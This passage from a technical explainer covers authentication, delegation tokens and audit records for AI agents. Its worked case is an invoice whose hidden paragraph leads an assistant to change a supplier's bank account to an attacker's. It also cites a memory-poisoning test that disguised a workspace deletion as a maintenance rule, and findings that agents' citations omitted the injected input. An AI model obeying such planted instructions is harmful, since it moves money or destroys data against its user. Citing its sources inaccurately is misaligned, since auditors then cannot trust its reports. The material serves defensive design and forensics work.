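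*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) mostly combines existing standards. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs its own identifier and short-lived credentials, like any other service. McGuinness reserves the `client_id` claim for the registered client and names the agent in `act`, but Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's identity in `client_id`. Their approach works with more existing software but requires each agent to have its own registration.

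In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues also set a stricter rule for approvals. A click on "Allow" in the host isn't sufficient authorization unless it's tied to a grant from the authorization server. The server could, for instance, send a request to Dana's phone, where the assistant can't approve it. They acknowledge that existing protocols don't handle approvals in the middle of a task very well.

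| Proposal | Latest version | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-behalf-of-user extension (Thilina and Dissanayaka) | 25 August 2025 | Expired and archived |
| OAuth Actor Profile (McGuinness) | 30 April 2026 | Individual draft, with a printed expiry date of 1 November 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens for Agents (Raut) | 22 May 2026 | Individual draft, with a printed expiry date of 23 November 2026 |
| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization (Kasselman and colleagues) | 6 July 2026 | Adopted by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which replaced it with its own draft, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` |

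The last proposal has made the most formal progress, as WIMSE, the workload identity group, has adopted it. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the subject, but the text may still change a great deal.

Some identity providers already mark agents in their own ways. Graeber found agent fields in Microsoft's sign-in log, for example, but those fields don't show what an outside application would find in the token it receives. McGuinness argues that companies have to rely on such proprietary conventions because there is no common format. Before Dana's company writes a policy that depends on `act`, it should ask the accounting vendor for a decoded sample token.

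### The injected update with a named agent

Suppose the host had used the token from the exchange on Friday 2 October, and the accounting system copied `act` into its log. The entry for Halden's record would have one new field, `actor`, beside the two that already identified Dana and the host:

```json
{
  "user": "dana-2087",
  "actor": "https://assistant.example/agents/31",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json"
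}
```

The auditor can now see that agent 31 made the change using Dana's authority. If Dana had made it in her browser, the entry would have no `actor` field. This is only a modest improvement on the original entry, because `client_id` already pointed to an assistant. It would matter more if Dana used two assistants from the same provider.

The larger benefit is that the accounting system could use McGuinness's classification to refuse bank changes whenever the current actor is an `ai_agent`. This rule would have stopped the injected update even if nobody had detected the hidden paragraph. It would also cover assistants that the company connects later, whereas a rule based on `client_id` needs a new entry for each product. But like the company's role policy, it would also block the Brook Street change that Dana wanted.

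After the loss, the company could also disable agent 31 alone. The sign-in service would stop issuing it tokens, while Dana and her colleagues' assistants kept their access. Its existing token might still work until it expired. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, an exchange creates no lasting link between the old and new tokens, so revoking one doesn't automatically revoke the other. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and in one of their examples the exchanged token lasts one minute, while Dana's lasts an hour.

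But the token would be identical if Dana had asked for the update:

| | Dana asks for the change | Halden's invoice prompts the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Dana | Dana |
| Actor | Agent 31 | Agent 31 |
| Scope used | `suppliers.write` | `suppliers.write` |
| Dana's request | "Change Halden's account" | "Summarise this week's invoices" |

Neither token contains the information in the last row. The host obtained Friday's token at 09:00, before Dana's request and before the model read the invoice, so the token could not have recorded the influence of either.

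A fresh token for each call wouldn't solve this by itself. The authorization server could bind the token to supplier 4471 and account `0005559034`, much as Kasselman and colleagues describe transaction tokens that fix the amount of a payment. Nobody could then change the account number as it passed through the vendor's services. But the host would take the attacker's account number from the model's call, so the token would protect that number from alteration.

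### Is identity the main missing piece?

Several of the people behind the Kasselman draft think the industry already has most of what it needs. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an essay about their work, calls the problem an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards. OAuth and the standards for workload identity are already deployed at very large scale, yet many proposals for agents reinvent parts of them.

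The case for putting identity first is strong where agents share service accounts, as they do in many organisations. Those organisations can't give one agent less access than another, disable just one, or tell which conversation to retrieve after an incident. A record of why an agent acted is much less useful if nobody knows which agent it was. Identity also helps prevent incidents, because a rule that applies to agents can block a dangerous call whatever caused it.

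Critics of this emphasis can point out that identifying an agent reveals less than identifying a conventional program, whose code usually shows why it made a change. Knowing that agent 31 made a change doesn't tell an investigator whether Dana, an invoice or a mistake by the model led to it. The company needs to know the cause before it disciplines Dana or makes a claim against the provider.

The identity proposals don't specify how to link a user's request to the agent's permissions and actions. An agent's task, which Kasselman and colleagues call its mission, has to be turned into a set of permissions, but they put that process outside their draft's scope. Their minimum audit record includes the agent, the user, the resource, the action, the authorization decision and an identifier for linking records, but not the user's request or the content that prompted the action. Raut allows extra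 provenance information in `agentic_ctx` without specifying its form. Kuehlewind and Birkholz, in *Agent Auditing Architecture*, say that effective auditing requires a link between what the user intended and what the systems did.

If a company's agents all use one service account, the main thing it lacks is probably a separate identity for each agent, because without one it can't restrict or investigate them individually. Dana's company already logs her identity and the assistant product, and it could have blocked the update with a policy based on `client_id`. But on 20 November it has no evidence of whether she asked for the change, and a more precise name for the assistant wouldn't provide any.

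### When the agent's name doesn't reach the log

The limited benefits of `act` depend on every system in the path handling it correctly. The accounting system could ignore the claim, since software that validates tokens normally skips claims it doesn't recognise. A token with `act` would then pass the same five checks as the plain one, and the log would again list only Dana and the client. Even a resource server that supports the profile might not check the agent, because in McGuinness's March version it evaluates the actor only if its local policy requires this.

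McGuinness proposes metadata that authorization servers and resource servers can publish to advertise their support. The company can also test the accounting system directly by denying a test agent access to one harmless operation, having that agent attempt it with Dana's authority, and checking whether the system rejects the call and logs the agent's name.

The shared `client_id` also makes blocking too broad. If the accounting vendor responded to Halden's case by blocking `https://assistant.example/client.json`, it would cut off every customer of the assistant's provider. If it blocked only Dana's use of that client, it would disable all her assistants from the provider, including any unrelated to invoices. McGuinness gives other cases where the client and the actor differ, such as plugins and programs that run on many devices under one registration.

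He proposes a remedy in a separate May 2026 draft, *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens*. It lets a client present a signed token identifying the particular client instance, including in some flows that don't use token exchange. That would give Dana's assistant a distinct identity without a separate registration for every customer. The accounting system would still have to trust whoever assigns the names not to give two assistants the same one.

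Chains can also break when a request passes from one organisation to another. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving and checking them across several exchanges. In Dana's case, the records agent's provider might issue a token that identifies Dana but omits the invoice assistant. The accounting system's log would then show only that the records agent acted for Dana. An auditor who asked the provider for the records agent's conversations would find a plain instruction to update supplier 4471. The invoice with the hidden paragraph would be in the invoice assistant's conversation, held by a company the log doesn't mention.

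McGuinness forbids an authorization server to drop an existing chain silently. If the server can't preserve the chain, it must reject the request. This rule helps only if every server follows it. Only the last issuer signs the current token, so if that issuer is dishonest or an attacker controls it, it can omit the invoice assistant from the chain or invent another agent.

Two companion drafts aim to reduce this dependence on the last issuer. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) adds a signed record of which issuer added each actor. *OAuth Actor Proofs* has each actor sign a statement confirming that it took part and naming the target it authorised. Both link their records into a chain, so a recipient doesn't have to trust the last issuer's account of the earlier steps.

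A complete chain may reveal more than a company wants to share, such as the names of its internal agents. Prasad and colleagues therefore define six profiles, some of which disclose only part of the chain. If the records agent's provider used one of these partial profiles, the accounting system might never receive the invoice assistant's name, and Dana's company would need the provider's records to find it.

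## Records from which a decision can be reconstructed

On 20 November, the auditor at Dana's company has one log entry for Halden's new bank account and can't tell from it whether Dana asked for the change. Suppose the host had written its own record of the call on 2 October and the company had kept a copy. The contents of that record should depend on what the auditor needs to find out.

Surapani and colleagues suggest that a system check whose authority each call uses, for what task, through which delegation chain, against which endpoint, and under what constraints. An auditor also needs to know what the model had read before the call and whether the call took effect. The record should include any field needed to distinguish two histories that require different responses.

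| Field | The auditor's question | Two histories that look the same without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's request | What did Dana ask for? | She asked for the new account, or she asked for a summary |
| Content read, with source and hash | What had the model read before the call? | The attacker's paragraph was in Halden's invoice, or it was in an email |
| Model and tool versions | What software produced the call? | The invoice misled the model, or a changed tool description did |
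| Exact call and arguments | What did the host send? | The model wrote the attacker's number, or the tool server altered a correct one |
| Subject and actor | Whose authority did the call use, and which program used it? | The invoice assistant made the change for Dana, or the records agent did |
| Token scope | Did the token permit the call? | Dana's approval covered the edit, or the accounting system failed to check it |
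| Policy version, rule and outcome | Why did the call get through? | A rule allowed it, or no check ran |
| Approval and what the prompt displayed | Did Dana knowingly approve the change? | She saw the new account number, or only "Allow this action?" |
| Result | Did the change take effect? | This call changed the record, or it failed and a later call succeeded |
| Shared identifier | Which conversation did the call belong to? | The summary led to the call, or another open conversation did |

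The host should copy the request from the channel Dana typed into, because a document can also contain text that claims to come from her. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply this rule strictly in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, a study of agent logs. If the original request is missing, they treat its contents as unknown, even when another document quotes it.

For the invoices, the record must include the extracted text that the model received, because the attacker's paragraph is invisible in the PDF. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, so the auditor can use it to confirm that a stored copy matches what the model read. The hash can't be used to recover the text, so somebody has to store the text too.

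Keeping that text can take a lot of space if the host does it carelessly. A model receives its whole context again at every step. If each of *n* steps adds about *c* characters and the host stores the full context each time, the total is:

c + 2c + … + nc = cn(n + 1) ÷ 2

If each step adds *c* bytes to the model's context, a host that logs the full context at every step stores 5,050*c* bytes over 100 steps. If it instead stores each piece once and refers to it by its hash afterwards, it stores 100*c* bytes plus the references.

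### The record for Halden's update

This is the full record of the injected call, with the hashes shortened. It assumes the host used the token that names both Dana and agent 31.

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-02T09:14:07Z",
  "trace_id": "5b8e1f0c9a7d42e6b3c4d5e6f7a80912",
  "span_id": "c41d7e02a9b35f68",
  "parent_span_id": "1f6a90b7d2c84e35",
  "user_request": {
    "id": "in-1",
    "channel": "chat window, signed in as dana-2087",
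    "text": "Summarise this week's supplier invoices"
  },
  "content_read": [
    { "id": "in-2", "source": "call 1, list_invoices", "sha256": "31c7..." },
    { "id": "in-3", "source": "call 2, get_invoice, Halden", "sha256": "a90e..." },
    { "id": "in-4", "source": "call 3, get_invoice, Brook Street", "sha256": "06fb..." },
    { "id": "in-5", "source": "call 4, get_invoice, Orrin", "sha256": "d852..." }
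  ],
  "versions": {
    "model": "example-model-2026-08",
    "host": "6.1.0",
    "tool_server": "3.8.1",
    "tool_definitions_sha256": "77b2..."
  },
  "call": {
    "id": 5,
    "name": "update_supplier",
    "arguments": { "supplier_id": "4471", "bank_account": "0005559034" }
  },
  "model_statement": { "cited_inputs": ["in-3"] },
  "authority": {
    "subject": "dana-2087",
    "actor": "https://assistant.example/agents/31",
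    "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
    "scope": "invoices.read suppliers.write"
  },
  "policy": {
    "version": "host-settings-12",
    "rule": "accounting: run without asking",
    "outcome": "allow"
  },
  "approval": { "requested": false, "displayed": null },
  "result": { "status": "success", "bank_account": "0005559034" }
}
```

The `content_read` list labels each text, for example as `in-3`, and links it to the tool result that supplied it. The labels apply only within this conversation. The host asked the model which inputs it relied on and stored the answer under `model_statement`, separate from the facts the host recorded itself. The `approval` field records that no prompt appeared. If the host left the field out, the auditor couldn't tell whether Dana saw no prompt or the host failed to record one.

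From this record, the auditor can tell that Dana didn't request the update in this conversation. She asked for a summary, and a host setting allowed the update to run without her confirmation. The stored text of `in-3` contains the hidden paragraph and the attacker's account number.

The record also helps detect use of the stolen token. A thief who sent the update directly to the accounting system would leave an entry there but no matching record from the host. An unmatched entry would suggest theft, although the host's recorder might instead have failed. A thief with enough control of the provider's servers could also forge the matching record.

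### Linking the logs

To match the two logs reliably, the accounting system and the host need a shared identifier. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines a common format for one. OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for monitoring software, uses the same identifiers. In Dana's case, the linking works as follows:

1. The host creates a random trace ID when Dana sends her request.
2. Each operation, which OpenTelemetry calls a span, gets its own ID and records the ID of the span that started it.
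3. The host sends the trace ID and the current span ID with each call, in an HTTP header.
4. The accounting system copies the trace ID into its audit log.

For the update to Halden's record, the header is:

```http
traceparent: 00-5b8e1f0c9a7d42e6b3c4d5e6f7a80912-c41d7e02a9b35f68-01
```

The W3C `traceparent` header contains the format version, the trace ID, the ID of the calling span and a flag indicating that the caller may have recorded the trace. An auditor can search the caller's and the receiving service's logs for the same trace ID instead of comparing timestamps.

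Companies use tracing mainly to find slow or broken software, so they often keep only a sample of their traces. An audit can't rely on a sample that might omit Halden's update. The header also contains no proof of who wrote it, so a thief could copy an old trace ID into a new request. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, September 2026 revision), a draft for the IETF, proposes adding identity, delegation and authorization state to trace context.

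A trace shows which operation started which, but the auditor may want to know something else. In the draft's example, an action record's `parent_id` refers to the user interaction that motivated the action. For Halden's update, the host would set it to refer to Dana's request for a summary. The auditor would see that the update doesn't fit the request, but the link wouldn't lead to Halden's invoice.

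PROV-DM, a W3C standard from 2013, can describe that missing connection. It models entities (such as documents and values), activities, and the agents responsible for them. The update took place in the model's third step, after one step that listed the invoices and one that fetched them. Some of the relations are:

```text
used(step-3, halden-invoice-text)
wasGeneratedBy(update-call, step-3)
wasDerivedFrom(bank-account-argument, halden-invoice-text)
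actedOnBehalfOf(agent-31, dana-2087, invoice-summary)
```

The `used` relation means only that the invoice text was among the model's inputs. The step also used Dana's request and the other two invoices, so `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` together don't show which input led to the call. `wasDerivedFrom` is a stronger claim, which the auditor can support for the account number by finding the same digits in the invoice. That match doesn't explain why the model decided to make an update.

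`actedOnBehalfOf` records that agent 31 acted for Dana and that she keeps some responsibility for the result. Its optional third value limits the relation to one activity, here the invoice summary. Naming the activity is fairer to Dana than recording only that the agent acted for her, but someone still has to decide whether the update was part of the summary.

### Three proposed designs

Three designs from 2026 cover much of Dana's record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) stores each action as one event and protects the log against later changes. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph called Agent-BOM ("Agent Bill of Materials"). The IETF draft divides the work among the user's software, the agent and the service, each of which keeps its own records.

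| | Agent Flight Recorder | Agent-BOM | IETF draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | September 2026 | May 2026 | Revised 7 September 2026 |
| Structure | A sequence of events | A graph of software components and steps in a run | Linked records from several parties |
| Content the model read | Sources and hashes | Outside content, context and links to later steps | Conversation records, with tool outputs preferably referenced by hash |
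| Policy and approval | Policy version, result and the prompt shown | Permission and confirmation attributes | Approvals and changes in permission |
| Tampering | Hashes and public commitments | Assumes that nobody tampers with the collected data | Optional signatures and independent logs |
| Test | Mostly synthetic runs | Four staged attack scenarios | None reported |

Agent Flight Recorder has eight fields: the proposed action, the policy evaluation, any human approval, the executed action, its effects, and the provenance of the content, code and delegation. Comparing the proposed action with the executed one would reveal whether a tool server had altered an account number. The field called "intent" contains the model's proposed action, not the user's intention. No field is specifically for the user's request, so Dana's company would have to add one.

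Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in synthetic logs and compared searches of structured fields with ordinary text searches. One text search for a policy check returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while the structured search returned only the right entry. This shows that named fields help, but the researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, and compared their system with plain text logs rather than a mature audit product.

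Agent-BOM preserves more of the sequence, with separate nodes for outside content, goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions. An auditor starts from a suspicious action, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, then applies a written rule. For Halden's update, the auditor would trace the tool call back through the model's decision and context to the invoice.

In one of Li and colleagues' tests, an attacker disguised a file-deletion command as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it in long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and deleted its workspace. The graph linked the deletion to the original message, a connection that a record of only one conversation would miss. If Dana's assistant had long-term memory, its records would need to link each memory it read to the conversation that created it.

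Li and colleagues ran all four scenarios, which covered ten categories of risk, on OpenClaw using GPT-5. They chose the attacks and wrote the rules themselves, and they report no error rate for ordinary runs. Their results show that the graph can represent these attacks, but don't measure how often an auditor using it would reach the right conclusion. The researchers also acknowledge that the graph will be incomplete if a framework doesn't expose enough of its internal steps.

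The three designs differ in whether they record the model's reasoning. Agent-BOM includes reasoning nodes, and the IETF draft allows reasoning traces where the model exposes them. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the traces out because they vary between models and may contain private material, and because contracts may forbid logging them. In Dana's case, leaving them out would lose little, because the request, the invoices and the call are firmer evidence than the model's explanation of its own behaviour.

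Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that dividing the records among several parties doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on such records (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

### Detecting changes to the record

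After Halden phones, a dishonest employee of the assistant's provider could edit the request in the record to read "Change Halden's account". Agent Flight Recorder makes such edits detectable with a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it:

previous-hash in entry *i* = H(entry *i* − 1)

Each log entry can store a hash of the previous entry. If someone then edits an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next. But someone who controls the whole log could also recalculate every later hash. To detect that, an outsider needs a hash saved before the edit.

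To make this practical, the recorder groups entries into batches of, say, 100. It combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole batch. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final hash is its root. The recorder then joins each root *Mₜ* to the previous result:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The symbol ‖ means placing one value after the other. The recorder publishes *Rₜ* on a public blockchain. The provider can later prove that Halden's entry belonged to the batch by disclosing that entry and a few hashes, without revealing the other 99 entries.

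Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 entries at ten positions for each type of attack:

| Type of tampering | Hash chain alone | With batches | With published hashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing or deleting an entry | 9 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Changing the order | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Showing two people different versions of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

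The hash chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. None of these methods can detect a call that never reached the recorder or verify new entries written after an attacker has taken over the host. For Halden's update, the accounting system's own entry provides a check for a call missing from the record.

The full system added only about 48 microseconds of processing per event at the median. It used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log, so a log of 100,000 events would take about 51 megabytes, not counting the documents the assistant had read. The researchers estimate that publishing the hashes would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, based on measured computation and assumed prices.

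The provider could send Dana's company the latest hash every hour, and the company could store it where the provider can't change it, so the company probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves say a timestamping service or shared log could be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor in advance. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic event logging only for high-risk AI systems. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

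### Keeping private text out of shared logs

The complete record contains Dana's words and three suppliers' invoices. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts this content and stores it separately from the chain of hashes. Each event has its own key, so the provider could let the auditor read the entry for Halden's update without exposing Dana's other conversations. But each event's key is derived from a key for the whole batch, so a court that compelled the provider to hand over the batch key would gain access to every event in the batch.

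Destroying one event's key doesn't effectively delete its content if the provider keeps the batch key, because the provider can then recreate the event key and read the text. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys would satisfy European privacy law in every case.

Publishing hashes instead of text helps, but a hash does little to hide a short value. Anyone with the hash of a ten-digit bank account number could hash all ten billion possibilities until one matched. The host can prevent this by adding a long random value before hashing and keeping that value private.

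If several services receive the same trace ID, they can combine their logs to follow Dana's activity. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier where it doesn't need to match records with the others. Dana's company would then keep the table that connects the identifiers.

### A correct answer without evidence

Investigators may not use a record properly, especially if a language model helps them read it. Yun and colleagues tested this on saved runs from AgentDojo's simulated bank. Three assistant models had to write a short explanation before each action and list the labels of the inputs they relied on, as the model does in Dana's record.

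The researchers selected 96 runs without regard to whether an attack had succeeded. In 64 of them, the assistant had used a text value, such as an account number, that they could trace. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the logs and answered three questions:

1. Did the value appear in the user's request?
2. Which earlier tool results contained it?
3. Which of those results did the assistant cite?

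Let *H* be the set of earlier results containing the value, *B* the labels that the assistant cited, and *m* the table that links each label to a result. The correct answer to the third question is:

J = H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B}

This means the results that contain the value and that the assistant cited. In one run, the assistant read a bill and sent money to the account listed on it, citing `in-3`. Without the table, a reader can see that the bill contained the account number but has no evidence that `in-3` refers to the bill.

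In 28 of the 64 cases, the third question couldn't be answered without the table. The readers did the following:

| Outcome in the 28 cases | Luna, no table | Luna, with table | Sonnet, no table | Sonnet, with table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly declined to answer | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gave a correct, supported answer | 0 | 21 | 0 | 24 |
| Made an unsupported claim | 21 | 5 | 26 | 4 |
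| Unsupported claims that matched the full record | 12 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet made unsupported claims in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of them were true. Its mistake was treating a plausible link as an established one, not failing to search the logs, since it had found every earlier result containing the value in all 64 cases.

Across all 64 cases, the table raised Sonnet's justified answers from 26 to 49, counting both supported findings and correct refusals to answer. Its agreement with the full record rose much less, from 46 to 49, so scoring only whether the answers were true would miss most of Sonnet's improvement. For Luna, justified answers rose from 38 to 49 and agreement from 43 to 49.

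If an investigator asks a second model to check the first one's answer, their agreement may add no evidence. In 11 cases without the table, both models gave the same true but unsupported answer. Replacing labels like `in-3` with random ones reduced Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14, but Sonnet still made 26.

A short program that matched text and looked up labels handled all 64 cases correctly, both with and without the table. The two readers each still got 15 cases wrong when they had the table with the original labels. Dana's auditor should therefore use ordinary software to check whether `in-3` refers to Halden's invoice, and use a model only to help find and explain the relevant passages.

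The study used one simulated bank and no human investigators. The researchers removed the table themselves, so the results don't indicate how often real systems lose it. But the results show that an export of Dana's record should include `content_read` along with the citation. Without that list, the auditor can probably guess what `in-3` means, but the evidence won't support the guess.

### Appearance, citation and cause

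A finding that the invoice was "the source" of the update could mean three different things:

| Claim | How to check it | What Dana's record establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The account number appeared in Halden's invoice | Search the text that the model received | Yes |
| The assistant cited the invoice | Look up the cited label in `content_read` | Yes |
| The invoice caused the update | Compare runs with and without it | Not by itself |

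Where a value appears can be strong evidence of its source. A model is very unlikely to produce the attacker's ten digits by chance, so if they appear only in Halden's invoice, the number almost certainly came from there. But the invoice doesn't show why the model updated the record. The model might have obeyed the hidden instruction, or it might have noticed the new number and overzealously updated the record.

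A citation is weaker evidence of what caused an action because the model writes it. In a separate set of attacks, Yun and colleagues found four relevant cases in which the assistant took a harmful action after an injection had reached it. In all four, the assistant's citation for the first harmful action omitted the input containing the attack, although in two it had cited that input earlier. An auditor who opened only the documents cited for that action would have missed the attack.

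The assistant's explanations also didn't improve the search for values. When the researchers added them and the citations to the tool log, Luna's correct answers to the second question fell from 60 to 55 out of 64, and Sonnet's fell from 64 to 63. These changes are too small to show that the explanations made the answers less accurate, but they give no reason to rely on the explanations.

Dana's company may not need to know the cause to treat her fairly. Her request and the absence of an approval prompt are enough to show that the record contains no instruction from her to change the account. The cause matters more for deciding what to fix, because removing a hidden instruction wouldn't stop an assistant that changes bank details without being told to.

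### Replaying the decision without the invoice

The auditor can test whether the attacker's paragraph caused the update by rerunning the model from just before it wrote the update. One set of runs uses the original context, and another omits that paragraph. Everything else, including the model, settings and tool definitions, must stay the same. The tools should be simulated so that the test doesn't change Halden's real record.

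Removing only the instruction and leaving the new account number is a better test than removing the whole invoice, which would also change Dana's task by leaving the assistant only two invoices to summarise. If the updates stop without the instruction, it probably caused them. If they continue, the model may be reacting to the number itself.

Let *p₁* be the share of runs that produce the update with the paragraph and *p₀* the share without it. If both rates are known exactly, then among runs with the paragraph that produced the update, the share that would not have done so without it is at least:

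(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

If the model makes the update in 60% of runs with the paragraph and 15% without it, at least 75% of the updates made with the paragraph would not have happened without it. This is evidence about the original call, but it doesn't prove what happened in that run.

These rates are hard to measure because the model's output varies. Yun and colleagues note that a hosted model may not give the same response twice, even with the setting that normally minimizes variation. If the paragraph leads to the update in 20% of runs, an auditor who does two runs has a 64% chance (0.8²) of not seeing the update at all. The auditor would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and more to estimate the rate with any precision.

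Yun and colleagues attempted a replay on the only suitable case they had, running it twice with the original content and twice with the suspected source removed. The harmful action didn't occur in any of the four runs, so they couldn't tell whether removing the source made a difference. With two runs per condition, zero occurrences is compatible with a true rate as high as 78% (the one-sided 95% upper limit).

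An auditor could run more trials if the same model is still available. By 20 November, the provider may have replaced the version Dana used on 2 October. The version field would reveal the change, but a replay on the new model would only show how that model responds to the invoice.
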